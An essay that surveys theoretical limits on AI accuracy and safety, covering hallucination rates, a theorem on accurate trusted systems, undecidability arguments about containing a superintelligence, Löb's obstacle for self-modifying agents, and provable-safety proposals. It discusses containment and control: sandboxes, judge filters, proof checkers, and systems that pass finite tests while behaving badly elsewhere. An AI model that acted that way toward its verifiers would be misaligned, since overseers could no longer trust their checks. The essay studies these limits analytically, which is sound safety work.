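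OpenAI's summary of this work, *Why language models hallucinate* (2025), compares two of the company's models on SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions. The older o4-mini answered 24% correctly and 75% wrongly, and abstained on 1%. GPT-5-thinking-mini answered 22% correctly and 26% wrongly, and abstained on 52%. The newer model made about a third as many errors, with almost as many correct answers.

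o4-mini guessed on about 99% of the questions it did not answer correctly, while GPT-5-thinking-mini guessed on about 33% of those it did not answer correctly. Both models are computable, so a limit common to all computable models cannot explain the gap. Differences in training are much more likely to explain it.

### A theorem about accurate and trusted systems

*Limitations on Accurate, Trusted, Human-level Reasoning*, by Rina Panigrahy and Vatsal Sharan, defines three properties. Its theorem already allows a model to abstain, so the fact that a model can say "don't know" does not refute it.

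- A system is accurate if it answers every question either correctly or with "don't know". If it uses randomness, it must have no chance at all of giving a wrong answer.
- A group of people trusts a system if its members assume that the system is accurate. They may rely on proofs, on tests or on both, and they may be mistaken.
- A system reasons at human level if it has some chance of solving every problem for which a human has a provably correct solution.

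The theorem is that no system has all three. To prove it, let A be a system that judges whether programs are "well-behaved", meaning that they stop on every input. In the simplest case, A always stops and uses no randomness. Let g be a program that runs A on g's own code. If A outputs "well-behaved", g loops forever, and otherwise g stops.

1. If A called g well-behaved, g would loop forever and A would be wrong. So an accurate A never calls g well-behaved.
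2. Since A gives some other reply, g stops. So g is well-behaved.
3. Anyone who trusts A can go through steps 1 and 2, and so prove that g is well-behaved.
4. A cannot give this answer, so it fails on a problem that people can solve.

The full proof in Panigrahy and Sharan also covers systems that use randomness or sometimes run forever. In that proof, g takes a program P and a finite record of A's steps in classifying P, and checks the record instead of running A. If the record is valid and ends in "well-behaved", g runs P on that same pair and puts "Not" in front of the result. Otherwise g returns 0. If an accurate A could classify g as well-behaved, g could be given its own text and the record of that classification. Its output would then have to be "Not" followed by that same output, which is impossible.

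Trust in A corresponds to consistency in Gödel's argument. A could also derive "if A is accurate, then g is well-behaved", just as Peano arithmetic proves "if Con(T), then G". People can conclude that g is well-behaved only by assuming that A is accurate, so their proof is only as reliable as that assumption.

The same thing can happen to a person. Suppose that a mathematician, Alice, never gives a wrong answer and says "don't know" when she is unsure. A clerk has instructions to ask her, "Will I ever stop?", and then to carry on forever if she says yes and stop otherwise. Alice cannot say yes or no without being wrong, because the clerk would do the opposite, so she has to say "don't know". Her colleagues, who trust her to be accurate, can prove that the clerk will stop. By the paper's definition, Alice therefore does not reason at human level. Her colleagues are no cleverer than she is,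 but the clerk's instructions depend on her answer and not on theirs. Likewise, a second AI system that assumed A to be accurate could prove that g is well-behaved.

The halting problem concerns programs that may run forever, but real machines have limited time, so the paper also gives a version with a deadline. Running a program for T steps always shows whether it stops within T steps. In this version, a program asks A whether the program itself will stop within T steps. If A answers no, the program stops, and otherwise it loops forever. An accurate A cannot answer no early, because the program would then stop before the deadline and make the answer false. The program therefore does not stop within T steps, and anyone who trusts A can prove this in a few lines. A must either abstain or wait until nearly T steps have passed. If T is a trillion, A needs about a trillion steps to give an answer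 that its users can work out almost at once. The theorem therefore still applies to finite machines, but in this version it limits their speed.

Panigrahy and Sharan also relax the demand for perfect accuracy. They call A calibrated if, whenever it says "halts" with some probability p above zero, the program halts with a probability within 0.25 of p, and similarly for "does not halt". Assuming that A always stops, they describe a program that runs A on the program's own text many times to estimate p. The program loops forever if its estimate is above one half and stops if the estimate is below.

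If p is above one half, the program almost never halts. If p is positive but below one half, it halts at least 99% of the time. If p is exactly one half, it halts at most 10% of the time, because it usually never finishes comparing. A is badly calibrated in all these cases, so a calibrated A never says "halts" about this program, which then halts at least 99% of the time. The paper concludes that A always abstains. This is slightly too strong, because the definition would still let A say "does not halt" occasionally. The theorem requires calibration on every program, so it does not rule out a system that is wrong about a few programs and right about nearly all those that people ask about.

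The first version of the paper, from September 2025, called accurate systems "safe" and used "AGI" (artificial general intelligence) for what the version for FORC 2026, a conference on responsible computing, calls "human-level reasoning". The newer, narrower terms fit the theorem better, because a system that never makes a false claim could still do harm, and one that outperformed people at almost everything would fail the definition of human-level reasoning because of g alone.

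Panigrahy and Sharan describe their result as worst-case and accept that an accurate, trusted system could still solve a vast number of interesting problems. They do not claim that people reason better than AI in general, and they note that human reasoning is also prone to error. They allow that looser definitions of the three properties might be compatible and still useful. But they point out that retraining A to handle g does not remove the limit, because there is a corresponding program that the new system cannot judge. They suggest, more speculatively, that such self-referential questions might come up in practice once systems are general enough. They also extend the theorem to other properties of a program's behaviour, including whether it ever enters a state defined as harmful.

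## Whether undecidability rules out a proof that an AI is safe

Panigrahy and Sharan's theorem, which they extend to harmful behaviour, concerns systems that people trust to be accurate. An older argument does not depend on trust and has the bolder conclusion that nobody could contain a superintelligence (a hypothetical AI far more intelligent than any human).

### Harm that waits for another program to stop

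Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues (2016), in *Superintelligence cannot be contained*, start from a generous assumption. Suppose that somebody has defined harm to humans precisely. Could there be a test, called Harm, that takes any program and any input and always answers correctly whether running the program on that input would do harm? They prove that there could not:

1. Take any program T and any input I. Write a new program that runs T on I in isolation, where it cannot affect anyone, and then performs an explicitly harmful action.
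2. The new program does harm if T stops on I. Otherwise it never reaches the harmful action.
3. Harm's answer about the new program therefore reveals whether T stops on I.
4. Harm would solve the halting problem, which no algorithm can do.

The argument attracted a lot of press attention when a journal published it in 2021. The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk at Cambridge replied with *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021), which accepts the theorem but points out that it concerns arbitrary programs, whereas engineers study particular ones. Similarly, Pythagoras's theorem has a proof even though no procedure can settle every mathematical statement.

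This is right, but a single program may have to handle infinitely many inputs, and the program in step 1 can be a single program that takes T and I as its input. No algorithm can predict, for every input, whether this program will do harm. But a designer only needs to know whether it does harm on *some* input, and it obviously does, so the designer rejects it.

The theorem also depends on a strict definition of containment, under which a control system must block every program that would do harm and allow all others. Suppose that the harmful action in step 1 is the only way to do harm. A cautious control system could block every program whose text contains that action. It would never let a harmful program through, but it would also block some harmless ones, such as the new program when T runs forever. The halting problem does not rule out such a system, or show how many useful programs it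 would have to reject.

Alfonseca and colleagues anticipate the point about particular programs by assuming that a superintelligence must be able to run any program, so predicting its behaviour would mean predicting all programs. CSER answers that engineers could build an AI that does not run arbitrary programs, since the problems people want solved are not arbitrary. People can also carry out any program with pencil and paper, but that hardly makes them unpredictable in principle.

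This answer is weaker now that AI agents routinely write and run their own code. A better one comes from the proof itself, where T is harmless because it runs in isolation. An AI can run any program inside a sandbox, an environment that restricts what the program can affect, with a limit on running time. The designer then has to verify the sandbox and control what the AI does with the results, and neither task requires predicting what every program will do.

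Alfonseca and colleagues also illustrate the practical difficulty with "busy beavers", the machines of a given size that write the most symbols before stopping. The five-state record holder in 2016 stopped after 47,176,870 steps, and there were about 40 other five-state machines that nobody had proved would run forever. In 2024 an online collaboration called the Busy Beaver Challenge produced a computer-checked proof that the record holder is the five-state busy beaver. People solved the problem for this size even though no algorithm solves it for every size. But the solution took decades, and the machines involved are tiny compared with any AI system.

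### Choosing a design that allows a proof

In *On Formally Undecidable Traits of Intelligent Machines*, Fox (2024) questions whether Rice's theorem applies to containment, because the theorem concerns only what programs output. Two programs could have identical outputs even though one of them writes a secret into its memory and erases it before answering. Anyone who can read the memory could steal the secret, so Fox counts only the other program as contained. Intelligence may not depend on outputs alone either, because a chatbot that took a year to produce each reply would hardly seem intelligent.

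Fox grants that undecidability follows if harm depends on outputs alone, as Alfonseca and colleagues assume, and suspects that containment is undecidable even on the broader definition. That is probably correct, because the four steps above do not use Rice's theorem and work for any definition of harm, as long as there is some harmless way to run T. So Fox's objection does not show that a universal test is possible. It is more useful as a reminder that designers can make a proof possible by restricting how a program works as well as what it outputs.

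In *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment*, Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2025) accept that no algorithm can judge arbitrary AI systems. Their main proposal is to start from a few components with a proven property and combine them only in ways that preserve it. For example, one short argument proves that infinitely many ordinary neural networks eventually stop. Each layer does a fixed amount of arithmetic, so a network with finitely many layers does a finite amount in total.

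Safety is harder to preserve than stopping when components are combined. One component might reveal the first half of a password and another the second half, though each would be harmless alone. Melo and colleagues therefore suggest adding a "judge" program that examines each output of the network. If the judge rejects an output, the system returns a default output that the judge accepts. The whole system then never gives an output that the judge rejects, whatever the network does. How much safety this guarantees depends on how well the judge identifies unsafe outputs, and Melo and colleagues say that defining a judge is the main practical difficulty.

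In *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment*, an earlier version of the paper, Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2024) point out that an agent can run forever even if the language model it uses always stops, because the agent calls the model in a loop. They propose a limit on the total number of steps. In their view, guaranteed stopping makes alignment decidable, though it does not make a system aligned.

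That last claim also requires a limit on the size of inputs. Consider a program that takes a number n, runs T for n steps, and does harm if T has stopped by then. This program always stops, but it does harm on some input if and only if T eventually stops, so no algorithm can decide which programs of this kind are safe. If every input is L bits long, one can test all 2^L of them, but inputs of just 1,000 bits give about 10^301 cases.

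### Which "for all" each theorem needs

Gumbau Mezquita argues that restrictions like these only move the problem elsewhere. The paper combines several theorems, each about an algorithm that must handle every member of some class. A theorem matters to a designer only if the designer must handle the whole class too.

| Limit | What one method would have to handle | Does a designer face this? |
|---|---|---|
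| Rice's theorem | Every program | No. The designer chooses the program. |
| Gödel's first theorem | Every true statement about safety, in one formal system | No. The designer needs only a few statements, and can change the system or the design. |
| Trakhtenbrot's theorem | Every statement about all finite structures | No. A particular statement may have a short proof. |
| Worst-case cost | Every specification of a certain kind, quickly | Sometimes. Checking even one finite system can take too long. |
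| Loss of safety through self-modification | Every program that a given rule might change | Only if the designer cannot restrict the changes. |

In 1950, Boris Trakhtenbrot proved that no algorithm can list all the statements of first-order logic, a standard logical language, that are true in every finite structure. Gumbau Mezquita uses this result, Trakhtenbrot's theorem, to answer the objection that real computers are finite. Gumbau Mezquita accepts that an exhaustive search can check one fixed finite system, but concludes that no algorithm can certify a safety property across all possible finite hardware.

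The theorem concerns a method that must judge *every* statement about all finite structures, and it does not prevent anyone from proving *one* statement about all finite structures. For example, a short induction proves that every finite queue, whatever its length, has a last member. Programmers can likewise prove that a sorting program works for lists of every length.

The time needed for checking is a more serious obstacle than undecidability. Chess has about 10^44 positions by Gumbau Mezquita's figure, so a complete search is possible in principle but would take far too long. The paper concludes that no verifier can approve only safe systems, approve all of them, and always work quickly. A designer can, however, let the verifier reject some safe systems. Gumbau Mezquita discusses an arrangement in which an AI must attach a proof of safety to each action and a fast checker refuses any action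 without one. The AI then cannot take safe actions whose proofs are too long. This restriction could be minor or crippling, depending on the system.

Another of the paper's theorems is a good argument against relying on tests alone. If a verifier observes a system's behaviour on finitely many inputs, some system will behave well on those inputs and badly on others. But Gumbau Mezquita applies this to every verifier that finishes in finite time, overlooking that a verifier can read a program as well as run it. If a program's text shows that it doubles whatever whole number it receives, one can prove without any tests that its output is always even.

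The same mistake affects the paper's argument about supervision. Gumbau Mezquita reasons that only another general AI could audit a general AI, and that this auditor would need its own auditor, and so on forever. But a proof checker can be a small program, even if finding the proof took great ingenuity, because it does not have to understand everything the AI might do.

The paper's results on self-modification use a rule that turns each program into its next version. For certain rules, no algorithm can tell for every program whether the next version has the same safety status. Gumbau Mezquita infers that no algorithm can take a program *already known to be safe* and decide whether its next version will be safe. This does not follow, as the paper's own example shows. In the example, a program is safe if it answers every input, and the rule produces a version that answers no input except possibly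 0. The next version is always unsafe, so an algorithm that could tell whether the status changed could also tell whether the original program was safe, which is undecidable. But if the original program is known to be safe, the correct prediction for its next version is always "unsafe".

The conclusion does hold for some other rules. For example, the next version might, whatever its input, search the old program's outputs for a 0 and answer only if it finds one. No algorithm can always tell whether the search will find a 0, even when the old program answers every input. But a designer has no reason to adopt that rule. If a system may change only how it searches for answers, while a fixed filter controls what it outputs, every later version is safe by the filter's standard. Gumbau Mezquita grants that restricting the permitted changes can avoid the theorem, but would somewhat limit self-improvement.

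*Robust AI Security and Alignment*, by Vassilev (2025) of the US standards agency NIST, claims a Gödel-type limit on alignment. But the unprovable statements in its proof are about how long a program must be to output a given text, not whether the text is harmful.

### A system that has to trust its own proofs

A designer might let an AI replace itself only if the AI can prove that the replacement is safe. A result related to Gödel's theorems does obstruct such a proof. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff described the problem in a 2013 paper, announced in the post *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI (OPFAI #2)*.

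Suppose an AI called A performs an action only if a formal system T proves that the action is safe. A can build a successor B, which follows the same rule but finds proofs faster. Before building B, A needs a proof in T that B will act safely.

1. A can prove that B will perform an action b only if T proves "b is safe".
2. To conclude that b is safe, A also needs "if T proves that b is safe, then b is safe".
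3. A cannot foresee which actions B will choose, so it needs a sentence of this form for every action B might consider.
4. By Löb's theorem, T proves such a sentence only if it already proves that b is safe.

So A can approve B by this route only if T already proves that every action B might consider is safe, and then B would not need to look for proofs. A could instead approve a successor that reasons in a weaker system, since a stronger system can prove a weaker one sound. But if this continued, each generation could prove less than the one before.

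The difficulty exists even if A never changes or builds a successor, because A cannot prove in general that its own future proofs will be right. Its designers had to assume that T is sound when they built A, and they can approve B on the same assumption. The obstacle arises when A has to approve B itself, using only T.

Yudkowsky wants proofs here because small risks accumulate. If each self-modification had an independent 0.1% chance of causing a catastrophe, the chance of at least one catastrophe in a thousand modifications would be about 63%. A proof carries no such risk at each step if its axioms are true. He also writes that the paper's model is very far from how a realistic AI would work.

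Researchers have since found several ways around the obstacle, all with limitations. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff constructed infinite sequences of agents in which each can justify activating the next and none falls below a set level of deductive power, but they regarded the puzzles as only partly solved. *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness* (2013) suggests letting the second agent think but not act, which for a self-modifying machine could mean restricting which parts of its code it may rewrite. This seems the most practical option, because a fixed checker could control all actions while the rest of the system improved.

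Other proposals change how the system reasons. *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) shows that standard logics of knowledge and belief run into Löb's theorem when agents can reason about themselves, and offers two logics that avoid it. *Formalizing the presumption of independence* (2022) considers a program that would estimate quantities from incomplete arguments instead of proving things. Such a program might be able to trust itself, but in 2022 nobody had a clear picture of how it would work.

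In *Understanding Trust*, Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025) study agents that reason with probabilities. Stuart Armstrong had observed that the Löb obstacle does not apply to such agents. They prove that a certain kind of agent never strictly prefers to modify itself if its success depends only on its behaviour and not on how it produces that behaviour. They call their results sketches and find this one unsatisfying, because the agent chooses its whole plan at once and so never has to trust a later decision. The theorem also concerns stability rather than safety, since an agent with harmful goals could be just as content to keep them.

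### What a proof would have to be about

The best-known case for proof is *Provably Safe Systems* (2023), in which Max Tegmark and Steve Omohundro argue that the only way to guarantee control of a general AI is to build it so that it provably meets requirements set by humans. Their argument relies on proofs being easy to check even when they are very hard to find. A powerful AI that nobody trusts could write a program together with a proof that the program meets its specification. People would then need to trust only the specification and a simple checker. However intelligent the AI was, it could not get a false statement past a correct checker working from true axioms. Melo and colleagues think their undecidability theorem supports this proposal because it favours designing systems for proof from the start.

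In *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024), Andrew Dickson raises objections that do not depend on Gödel's theorems. A proof is about symbols, and it applies to the world only as far as the symbols describe the world correctly. Dickson argues that physics, chemistry and biology do not provide complete enough rules for proofs about the most worrying threats, and that measuring the starting conditions accurately enough would be very hard.

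One could prove that the software of a machine that makes DNA to order never accepts a sequence on a fixed list, but proving that the machine never makes anything dangerous would require a model of what every possible sequence could do in a living body. Dickson's objections are therefore stronger than the appeal to undecidability. They apply to a single, fixed system, and a designer cannot avoid them just by writing simpler code.

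Proof is much more feasible when the specification concerns only the computer. In 2016 Alfonseca and colleagues wrote that formal verification was available only for highly restricted classes of programs and inputs. It was also slow. Verifying seL4, the core of an operating system, took 20 person-years, but it produced a proof that the code behaves as its full specification requires. Undecidability did not prevent this, because the proof concerned one particular program, which its developers could write with verification in mind.

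Many useful proofs would establish much less than the overall safety of an AI. For example, a proof might show only that a program cannot crash with a memory error on any input up to a certain size, without covering larger inputs or other kinds of error.

Both kinds of proof concern events inside a computer, which have exact definitions, so neither is an answer to Dickson's argument. To prove that a language model never helps anyone make a weapon, someone would first have to define exactly which answers count as help.
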